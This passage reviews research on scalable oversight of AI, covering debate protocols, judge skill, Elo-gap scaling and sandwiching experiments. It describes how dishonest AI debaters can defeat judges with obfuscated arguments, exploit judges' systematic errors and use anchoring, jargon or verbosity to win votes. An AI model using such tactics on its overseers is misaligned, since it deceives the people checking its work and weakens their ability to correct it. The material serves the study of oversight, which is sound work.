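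The dishonest debater can then defend each claim with two more, using another uncertain fact each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. If each uncertain fact is as likely to be true as false, each claim has the same chance of being the false one. An honest debater who has to challenge one claim will choose correctly about once in a thousand debates. In the others, the judge checks the challenged claim, finds that it is true and sides with the dishonest debater.

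The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for their physics problems, and less than half of one already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Even that may not be enough, because a judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent claims in an argument should be only about 55% sure that they are all true. A dishonest debater can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere without having to find it.

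This considerably weakens the theoretical case for debate. The theorem that debate can answer any question in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false claim. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use randomness and has a small chance of error. In practice, the honest argument must be short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

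An expert judge would probably do better, for two reasons. Experts have concepts that let them follow an argument in fewer, larger steps, so there are fewer steps where an error could go unnoticed. Experts also share hunches that are hard to justify. In the discussion under their post, Barnes and Christiano describe an honest debater who has solved many physics problems and feels that one way of setting up a problem will get messy. A layperson can't check that feeling, but a judge who has solved the same kind of problem may share it.

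However, an expert judge wouldn't necessarily find the flaw. The debaters usually know more about the question than the judge does, and they couldn't find it. A suspicious expert would have to reject the whole argument, and might reject some true arguments in the same way. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown their transcripts to other experts, so we don't know how much an expert judge would have helped. Their screening does show that choosing judges who score well on a reasoning test doesn't solve the problem.

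### Errors that debaters can seek out

Obfuscated arguments can defeat a judge who never makes a mistake. Systematic errors are a problem even when the debaters know where the flaw is, because the judge gets the decisive question wrong every time. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a protocol that tolerates some such errors. He assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are.

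Irving's proposal gives Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, the right to overrule the human on some questions. Bob must commit to a rule for which questions he will overrule, and the rule may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. A list of those questions would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on random questions from μ shows whether it overrules too many. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up despite errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

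This may be too much to ask of her. Suppose ε is 1% and μ covers everything people ordinarily ask. Questions about one bridge make up far less than 1% of that, so Bob could overrule the human on all of them, and Alice could never show that the bridge is safe. A reader raised a similar objection under Irving's post, using the problem of whether a given computer program ever stops.

Irving points out the opposite danger, that debaters who seek out a judge's blind spots, as Bob could in the 1,024-step example, also change which questions reach her. If she is right about 99% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but all her errors concern vehicle weights, she may still be wrong about nearly every question she has to decide. Researchers can instead measure her errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask, since the debaters' behaviour shows which questions these are. They would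 still need to test the assumption that she gets nearly all of them right.

A pass mark for judges has the same problem if the test uses ordinary questions. Measuring ε is also hard, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. One suggestion in the discussion of Irving's post is to compare the judge's answers with those of a team that has more expertise and more time. An organisation would therefore need experts to test whether less expert judges are good enough.

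Errors can concentrate where the judge is weak even if the debater isn't malicious. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training alone can have this effect when AI systems do safety research. Optimisation removes the kinds of mistake that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. Reviewers would then see fewer errors over time, whether or not the work was getting better.

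The ability a judge needs may also rise as models improve. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier research that seemed to show simple oversight methods working. They found that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results, and that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable. An evaluator who does well with one model may therefore do badly with its successor.

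### A gap instead of a threshold

If the required ability rises with the model, it may be more useful to measure the gap between the overseer and the system than to look for a fixed threshold. Engels and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. In the standard Elo formula, a player rated D points below the opponent has an expected score of

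1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The expected score is 50% with no gap, 36% with a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800. The score falls gradually, with no sudden drop, so anyone setting a pass mark would have to decide how much risk to accept.

The chess formula can't be applied directly to oversight, because the two sides play different roles and the rules may favour one of them. Engels and colleagues therefore compared AI models in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors hidden in code, and wargames. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that, for a given Elo gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Using this approach for people would mean giving each person a single rating, which can't show that a driver and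 a mathematician each know things the other doesn't.

In their own experiments, from May 2026, Elasky and colleagues examined more closely when debate helps a weak judge. Their judges were also AI models. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for it. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Consultancy had no critic. In both cases, the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Consultancy was a fairer comparison than in earlier studies because the proposer defended its own solution, not an answer assigned by a coin toss.

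They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and how many percentage points debate added to the judge's score compared with consultancy.

| Task | Debater and its solve rate | Judge and its solve rate | Gain from debate |
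|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

A judge's ability to solve the problems itself doesn't determine whether debate helps. On the code problems, the judge that could solve 65% benefited from debate and those that could solve 59% and 52% did not, which looks like a threshold. But on the logic puzzles, judges that could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% gained just as much. There could still be a threshold in some more general ability, because the three pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

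Elasky and colleagues propose two narrower conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. For example, if the critic claims that a program crashes when it receives an empty list, the judge must work out what the program does with an empty list, rather than merely note that the critic has doubts. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic was better than the judge at solving the problems but only about as good at recognising incorrect solutions. Adding a critic also made those judges less likely to check the solution, by tens of percentage points.

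Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. They approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected roughly the same share of the correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. But in the theory, each further turn extends what a judge can decide. The experiments don't refute this, because these judges could see the whole problem and solution, and one good objection may have been enough.

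Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis, and five pairings can't establish that it holds generally. The study also tests only half of the threshold hypothesis. Debate didn't help two of the judges, but it didn't mislead them. Irving and Askell worried about debaters trained to exploit a judge's weaknesses, but these critics had no such training and could say what they believed. The condition about checking could also apply to people, since someone who knows little about programming may still be able to trace an empty list through ten lines of code, and an expert in a hurry may not do so.

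## Do some people judge debates better, and are they the experts?

Some people probably judge debates better than others, but there is little evidence that they are the experts. Comparing judges fairly is hard because someone who already knows the subject may reach the right answer without weighing the arguments well. Researchers avoid this problem by letting the debaters read a source text that the judge can't see. If the text is an obscure science-fiction story, a mathematician and a truck driver start out knowing equally little about it, so any lasting difference between their results comes from judging skill rather than domain knowledge.

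### Nineteen judges who hadn't read the story

Michael and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at New York University in 2023. Each question was about a story of roughly 28,000 characters and had one correct and one incorrect answer. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone who could read it without a time limit got them right. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge commented, gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

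Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. At least 15 of the 19 had a year or more of competitive debating experience, so the group was far from representative of the public.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%, because some of the official answers were doubtful. They based this estimate on the debaters' ratings, made after each debate, of whether the official answer was correct, and counted ambiguous answers as half right.

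Individual judges varied a good deal around the average. The top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Two judges who were each right 84% of the time would have only about a 0.2% chance (0.84³⁶) of getting all 36 right, so the top two's record looks like strong evidence of exceptional skill.

However, Michael and colleagues picked out this pair after seeing everyone's results, and the luckiest judges in any group tend to end up at the top. If eight equally good judges each decided 18 debates (144 in total, close to the actual 154) and had an 84% chance of being right each time, each judge would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least two of the eight would have one is also about 4%, which is still small but more than twenty times 0.2%.

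The two judges may well have been skilled and lucky. A pair performing at the estimated ceiling of 92.5% would get 36 out of 36 only about 6% of the time. The ceiling may also be too low because, as Michael and colleagues point out, people can sometimes guess which answer the question's author intended even when they think that answer is wrong.

The usual way to tell skill from luck is to test the same people again. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years instead of drifting back towards the average, so luck is a poor explanation of their success. A record of 36 correct verdicts from one round of data collection can't support such a strong conclusion.

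### How much the judge matters with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates differences in skill from chance. It measures skill in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a judge is right. In human debates, the average judge scored 1.8, and the standard deviation between judges was about 0.45 (a variance of 0.2). The average judge would therefore be right 86% of the time. If skill follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, about two-thirds of judges are within one standard deviation of the average and would be right between 79% and 90% of the time.

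The model adds a separate variance for each of the other conditions, including those where GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or the human adviser. The table applies the same conversion to all four conditions, assuming that a judge's general skill is independent of any skill specific to one condition.

| Condition | One standard deviation below average | Average judge | One standard deviation above average |
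|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| AI debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The choice of judge matters least in human debate, where the weaker and stronger judges are 11 percentage points apart. In AI consultancy the gap is 45 points. These are rough estimates, since there were only 76 AI consultancies, or about four per participant, and the published model gives no margins of error for the variances. But the pattern makes sense, because a skilled opponent in a debate helps every judge by exposing false claims, while a judge in a consultancy has to find them alone.

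The participants' notes suggest how the best judges of AI advisers may have succeeded. Participants discovered that an AI arguing for the wrong answer would often reveal that it was wrong if the judge asked for a summary of the whole story or asked about the other answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Knowing these tricks would have given a judge a large advantage, but it may not have lasted, because the tricks exploited weaknesses of one 2023 model.

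### Which mistakes were the judge's

A judge can reach the wrong verdict through no fault of their own, for example because the honest debater overlooked the best evidence. Michael and colleagues read the debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A case could have several causes, so the percentages in the table don't add up to 100.

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
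|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |

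The judges' most common mistake was inattention, and some also ended the debate too early. They could have avoided all the mistakes in the table without knowledge of science fiction or any other subject. They needed to read carefully, keep the question in mind and notice when they were relying on a hunch.

Inattention accounts for a larger share of the errors in debates, but it contributed to wrong verdicts about equally often in both conditions. The shares are consistent with about 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so inattention contributed to about nine wrong verdicts in 154 debates and five in 96 consultancies, or between 5% and 6% of cases in each. The opponent removed the adviser's ability to hide evidence, which contributed to wrong verdicts in 13 consultancies, or 14% of the total. Debates could still go wrong because the honest debater failed to use important evidence,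 as in about 11 of the 24, or because the judge wasn't paying attention.

A debater can still correct a judge's mistake. One debate was about whether Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story who sells small arms to two Cubans, wanted to use them as scapegoats (the right answer) or to make trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the right answer quoted a passage about the police finding a cache of small arms. The judge overlooked it, complained that this debater hadn't mentioned arms, and put the chance of the wrong answer at 70%. The debater pointed to the quotation, the judge apologised, and by the end the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, an adviser defending the wrong answer persuaded the judge. Michael and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference between debate and consultancy, so it doesn't show how often debaters correct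 a judge's mistake.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

Organisations most need human judges for questions whose answers nobody knows, so they can't always choose judges by accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and trained them to judge debates. They then kept the 21 who did best on agreement with the other judges and quality of explanation. Khan and colleagues deliberately ignored whether the verdicts were correct, so that the selection method would also work where no answer key exists.

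The questions came from the same collection of stories that Michael and colleagues used, but AI systems did all the arguing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the one most likely to persuade was then selected. The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when people saw only the question and the two answers. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much the 21 judges differed or whether those selected were the best of the 30.

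Selecting judges for agreement works well if their mistakes are mostly random, because a careless judge will often disagree with colleagues who have read the debate properly, and so will score badly. It works less well if most judges share a systematic error. Suppose ten people judge a debate about a contract that defines "biweekly" as every two weeks, and eight of them take it to mean twice a week. The two who read the definition will be right but will score badly for disagreeing with the majority. The second measure, grading the judges' explanations, could correct this, but only if the grader knows or checks the definition.

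Khan and colleagues also compared AI models as judges. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates without seeing the stories, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate across the whole range of debater persuasiveness. Models that saw only the question and answers scored 48%, no better than guessing, so they evidently hadn't memorised the stories. This is fairly direct evidence that judges with the same information can differ in skill, but these judges were AI models, and the gap in general ability between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo may be unlike any gap between two people.

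The human judges did no better when they could ask the debaters questions after each round. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because judges can use questions to direct the debate towards whatever is unclear. The most common error they found was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations. Even a skilled judge cannot supply quotations that the debaters left out.

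Both experiments are now dated, because their AI debaters were versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The debaters in the New York experiment argued poorly, with about a third of what they quoted repeating earlier quotations. Judges who were not misled by such debaters might be misled by better ones. Both studies also measured the judge's skill at only one kind of task, reading about fictional events with verified quotations available.

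### Detective stories and manipulative debaters

A more recent study recruited a much broader group of people and asked what they already knew. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by presentation alone. It used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, to set the scene, make its case, and answer its opponent. The participants read the debate but not the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit.

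In most debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a weakness in human judgement. There were four such styles:

- Anchoring keeps returning to the facts that the debater presented first.
- Fallacies are faulty arguments that sound valid, such as offering only two possibilities when there are more.
- Jargon replaces plain words with technical or legal ones. For example, a debater might say that a suspect had "unsupervised custodial access" to a room that he merely walked past.
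- Verbosity adds length and detail without strengthening the argument.

Debaters sometimes used the style to argue for the truth and sometimes to argue against it, so Liu and colleagues could distinguish a debater who wins by manipulation from one who wins by being right.

After exclusions, 369 people recruited through an online platform each judged one debate. When the side that spoke first used a manipulative style, 66.9% of participants chose that side, compared with 49.7% when the second side used one. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using the style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four styles produced a shift of between 7 and 11 points, but there were too few participants per style to establish any of these effects separately.

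Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if the style swayed at least one model and moved none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore measure a style's effect after some selection for effectiveness, not the effect an average long-winded debater would have. But debaters trained to win would also keep whatever worked, and they would have far more than six verdicts to learn from.

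Average accuracy was about 51% with or without manipulation, because Liu and colleagues gave the honest and dishonest sides the same styles equally often. The votes honest debaters gained by using these styles offset the votes they lost when their opponents used them. A dishonest debater has more reason to rely on style, since the evidence is less likely to help. If only dishonest debaters used these styles, the same shift in votes would reduce accuracy.

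### Experience didn't help

Liu and colleagues asked participants about four kinds of experience that might make someone a better judge: judging debates, taking part in debates, familiarity with detective stories and puzzles, and familiarity with the style of manipulation they had just seen. None of the four was associated with higher accuracy. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, while the least familiar were right 58% of the time.

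This result is too weak to show that mystery readers make bad judges. The very familiar group had only 86 people, so the margin of error on their 42% is about ten points either way. Liu and colleagues were also exploring the data rather than testing a prediction made in advance, and they looked at several measures. With four independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant when there is no effect. The comparison between the two groups of mystery readers only just passed the 5% level (p = .048).

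The finding of no benefit also has limits. Participants rated their own experience, and nobody checked their ratings. Someone who called herself very familiar with mysteries may have watched many detective programmes without having a detective's skills. Overall, participants were right only about half the time, which is about what chance would give. If the debates contained too little usable evidence for a good judge to find the culprit, real experts would also have scored about 50%, and the experiment couldn't have detected their skill. Each person judged only one debate, so Liu and colleagues could compare groups but couldn't identify individuals who were consistently good.

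The result on manipulation is more informative because the styles did change people's votes, so there was an effect that experience could have prevented. Participants who knew a style well, such as anchoring, followed it just as often as those who didn't. Each additional point of familiarity on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the manipulative side by 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). Liu and colleagues note that training doesn't protect people in court either, where earlier research has found that trained judges are prone to anchoring and to errors in statistical reasoning.

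However, the 88 people who correctly said which side was using a manipulative style in the debate they were judging voted for that side 48% of the time, against 63% for everybody else. Recognising manipulation may weaken its effect. But participants answered the question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. Also, 49% of people reported manipulation in debates that had none, compared with 55% in debates that did.

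Even the people who correctly identified the manipulative side were barely more accurate than everyone else (52% versus 51%). That side was telling the truth in about half of the debates, so distrusting it protects a judge when it is lying but leads them to reject a correct answer when it isn't. A skilled judge has to ignore the style and assess the argument itself, which is harder than voting against whoever sounds manipulative.

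### The story mattered more than the judge

Accuracy differed much more between the four stories than between types of judge. Liu and colleagues report accuracy by story for the 242 people whose written explanations they analysed.

| Story | Share of judges who were right | Side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 72% | accused the culprit |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 66% | accused the culprit |
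| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | 51% | accused an innocent suspect |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | 29% | accused an innocent suspect |

Judges' accuracy differed by 43 points between the easiest and hardest stories, while the largest gap between groups of judges was 16 points, between people who were more and less familiar with mysteries. On *The Missing Briefcase*, judges did worse than chance, whatever their experience.

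The stories may not have caused all of this difference. Every debate about a given story used the same speaking order, and the truthful side spoke first for the two easiest stories. Across all debates, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side opened and 41% when it didn't. Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage of speaking first, but with only four stories, we can't tell whether speaking first made a case more convincing or those two stories were just easier.

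The verdicts on *The Diamond Necklace* suggest how good judges reached their decisions. Someone steals a necklace that a wealthy hostess left on her bed during a party. One guest, a retired colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels that leave dents in the thick carpet. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence such as the dents, 29 were right. Only four of the 16 who gave other reasons were right, and many of the rest reasoned that the colonel's pockets would have made it easy to hide the necklace.

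A judge doesn't need to know about jewellery or police work to see why the heel marks matter. They connect a particular guest to a particular place, while the pockets show only that the colonel could have carried the necklace away. A judge who made that distinction would have done well here. The same approach didn't help with *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, in which people who relied on physical evidence were right 63% of the time and the others 76%. In the two hardest stories, hardly anyone cited physical evidence. A rule for weighing evidence can therefore help someone judge one case well without making them a good judge in general.

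Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from manipulation either. In manipulated debates, those who relied on it chose the manipulative side 69% of the time, slightly more often than average. They may have found a sound reason for their verdict in the more manipulative speech.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

In 91% of debates in the New York experiment, judges began undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, as one would expect for a story they had never read. Overseers will seldom be so neutral about a medical treatment or a tax policy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who started with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, and concluded overall that debate helped people assess controversial claims.

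Experts have more prior beliefs than laypeople, which complicates comparing the two as judges. These beliefs often help. A pharmacist who hears a debater claim that two common drugs are safe together may already know that they aren't, and will reject the claim however well it is argued. But if the advice on these drugs has changed since she trained, she may confidently dismiss the debater who is right. A layperson with no opinion would have to rely on the evidence in the debate, so he would do worse than the pharmacist in the first case but could do better in the second.

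In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell mention evidence from forecasting research that domain expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts. They suggest that judging skill might carry over from one subject to another even though knowledge often doesn't. For example, a judge who is good at spotting unanswered objections in physics debates might also spot them in law debates. None of the experiments by Michael et al., Khan et al. and Liu et al. tested this, because each used only one kind of question. They also didn't show the same debates to domain experts and laypeople, which would be the most direct way to find out what expertise adds.

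### When the judge misunderstands the question

Domain knowledge can help a judge understand the question. In Irving and Askell's informal debate about P and BPP, the layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The debaters could show the judge a short passage from a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but no page that answered the question directly. Irving and Askell kept the judge's involvement to a minimum because they wanted to show the finished transcript to other laypeople without giveaways, such as a long pause while the liar thinks.

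A computer scientist would have understood the question at once, which takes much less expertise than finding a flaw in a proof. That expertise may also be easy to replace, since a short explanation from the honest debater might have been enough. Irving and Askell describe the misunderstanding as "easy but important" to correct. Such mistakes are more likely when the subject is technical, but they also happen with questions in plain English. In the New York experiment, misreading questions of this kind contributed to about four of the 24 debates that judges got wrong.

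Irving and Askell suggested letting the judge ask questions, but this made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps this is because questions about a short story leave a judge less to misunderstand than a question about complexity classes. A judge who doesn't realise she has misread the question also won't think to ask about it. In the debate about the Russian spy, the judge didn't ask whether anybody had mentioned small arms. The mistake came to light because the judge had to comment after each round, and the debater could see from the comment what the judge had missed.

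## Can a non-expert with an AI assistant match an expert?

Non-experts usually do better with an AI assistant than alone, but the studies below give little reason to think they match experts. In the best-known experiment, the assistant closed a little over half of the gap between non-experts and experts. Later work suggests that much of the improvement came from non-experts adopting the assistant's answers, which helps only when the assistant is usually right.

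### What each party contributes

Sandwiching is meant to measure how far laypeople fall short of experts. Debate experiments that hide a story from the judge can't measure this, because understanding one story doesn't take years of training. Sandwiching comes from Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a post about getting AI models to use their abilities as people intend in areas where the models are, or could become, better than people.

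The non-experts' score without help is the baseline. The model's own score is what they could get by copying its answers, and the experts' score is the standard to match.

Suppose shopkeepers answer 50% of a set of tax questions correctly, a model answers 70% and accountants answer 90%. If the shopkeepers reach 80% with the model's help, they have closed three-quarters of the gap to the accountants. Copying the model's answers would have given them only 70%, so they have also contributed something themselves. If they reach 65%, the model has helped them, but they would have scored higher by copying all its answers.

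Bowman and colleagues describe a full research programme in which non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and experts check the result only afterwards. If the experts find faults, the researchers improve the method and start again. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because one day there may be no expert who can check the result.

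### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and no experts took part. An answer key determined which answers were correct, and the expert standard came from earlier publications.

The data-labelling company Surge AI hired ten people, five for each of two tasks. Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. One task used MMLU, whose questions come largely from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. The other used QuALITY, whose questions are about long passages, mostly short stories. Reading a passage normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant parts.

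The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. Each participant answered 100 questions with it and then a different 100 without any outside help. They saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in real oversight of this kind. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves.

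| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert standard | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap to experts closed | 55% | 63% |

In the "best method", the model reasoned through each question 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt that a second model rated highest. The last row shows the improvement from assistance as a share of the gap between unassisted people and experts. For MMLU, this is (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), or 55%. These shares are rough because each condition used only 100 questions and four people's answers.

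The expert standards aren't very solid either. The 90% for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of experts would score, made without assembling one. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who could read without a time limit, so an "expert" there is any educated adult who has read the whole story.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group, so the results come from four people per task. Working alone, the person excluded from the MMLU group scored 84%, and the one excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89%. Both beat the model, so they weren't the non-experts that sandwiching requires. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

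If the two high scorers were honest, choosing the right person made more difference than providing the assistant. On MMLU, the assistant raised the other four participants from 57% to 75%, while the high scorer got 84% without it. On QuALITY, it raised the other four from 49% to 77%, while the high scorer got 89% without it. Bowman and colleagues identified the two by their high scores, which biases the comparison in their favour, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 27 or 40 points over 100 questions.

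Assistance also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy of 75%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, the group reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions and was wrong on about one in five of those.

One participant made such a mistake despite being careful. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. The participant asked about the options separately and cleared the conversation between queries so that the assistant couldn't simply repeat itself. The assistant's answers twice favoured a democratic or participative style and rejected the authoritarian one, and the participant chose "democratic". Asking again didn't help because the assistant's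 error was systematic.

### Did the participants add judgement or defer?

The participants' notes describe several ways they guarded against the assistant's mistakes without needing to know the subject. They learned to trust it on simple facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked it to define the terms in a question before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them too early. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check that they were genuine.

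*Confirmation Bias* reanalyzes these results and suggests that, on MMLU, participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and the difference was larger when the experiment was repeated (3.6 and 5.8). If cross-examining the model were the main source of the improvement, one might expect longer conversations to lead to correct answers more often. But people also ask more about hard questions, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination was useless.

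Participants could have scored about as well as they did on MMLU by simply copying the model whenever they didn't know the answer. Suppose they knew the answers to some questions and guessed the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they would have to know about 43%, since guessing among four options would add another 14 points. If they answered those 43% themselves and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

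This calculation assumes that the model did as well on questions the participants didn't know as on the others. It probably did worse, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. If so, copying would have scored below 76%, and the participants must have contributed some judgement. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the participants' actual score, and the reanalysis found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Judgement may have mattered more for the QuALITY stories because people could check what the assistant told them.

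### When copying would have been better

*Confirmation Bias* also reports two new studies, in which participants were unlikely to know much that the model didn't. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's direct answers were right on exactly three.

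Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

The participants caught some of the model's mistakes. Each had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. By departing from the model's answers, they therefore gained about nine percentage points of accuracy and lost about 13.

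Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the answer by combining what it told them. The remaining 12 were mostly misclicks or lucky guesses. Participants therefore clearly reached the correct answer through their own reasoning in 40 of 192 cases, or 21%.

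Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not significant. They did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it is encouraging for debate because those are the questions where an overseer is needed.

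Better reasoners were only slightly better overseers. Participants' accuracy correlated with their scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and logical deduction (0.15), which would account for about 6% and 2% of the differences in accuracy between people. However, a score based on four questions is largely luck, so the true relationship could be stronger.

The second study gave people internet access and more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects (two areas of law, surgery and Lojban translation). For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using other AI systems. GPT-4 gave its own answer rather than one assigned by a coin toss, and was right on 75% of the questions.

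Half the freelancers also received six guiding questions from GPT-4 for each test question. This group scored 73% and the other 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the 12 test questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts in each field thought only 28 of its 72 guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Suppose an answer about surgery states its facts correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them. A surgeon would see that the conclusion doesn't follow, but a layperson who looks up the facts and finds them true may take that as a sign that it does, and trust the conclusion more.

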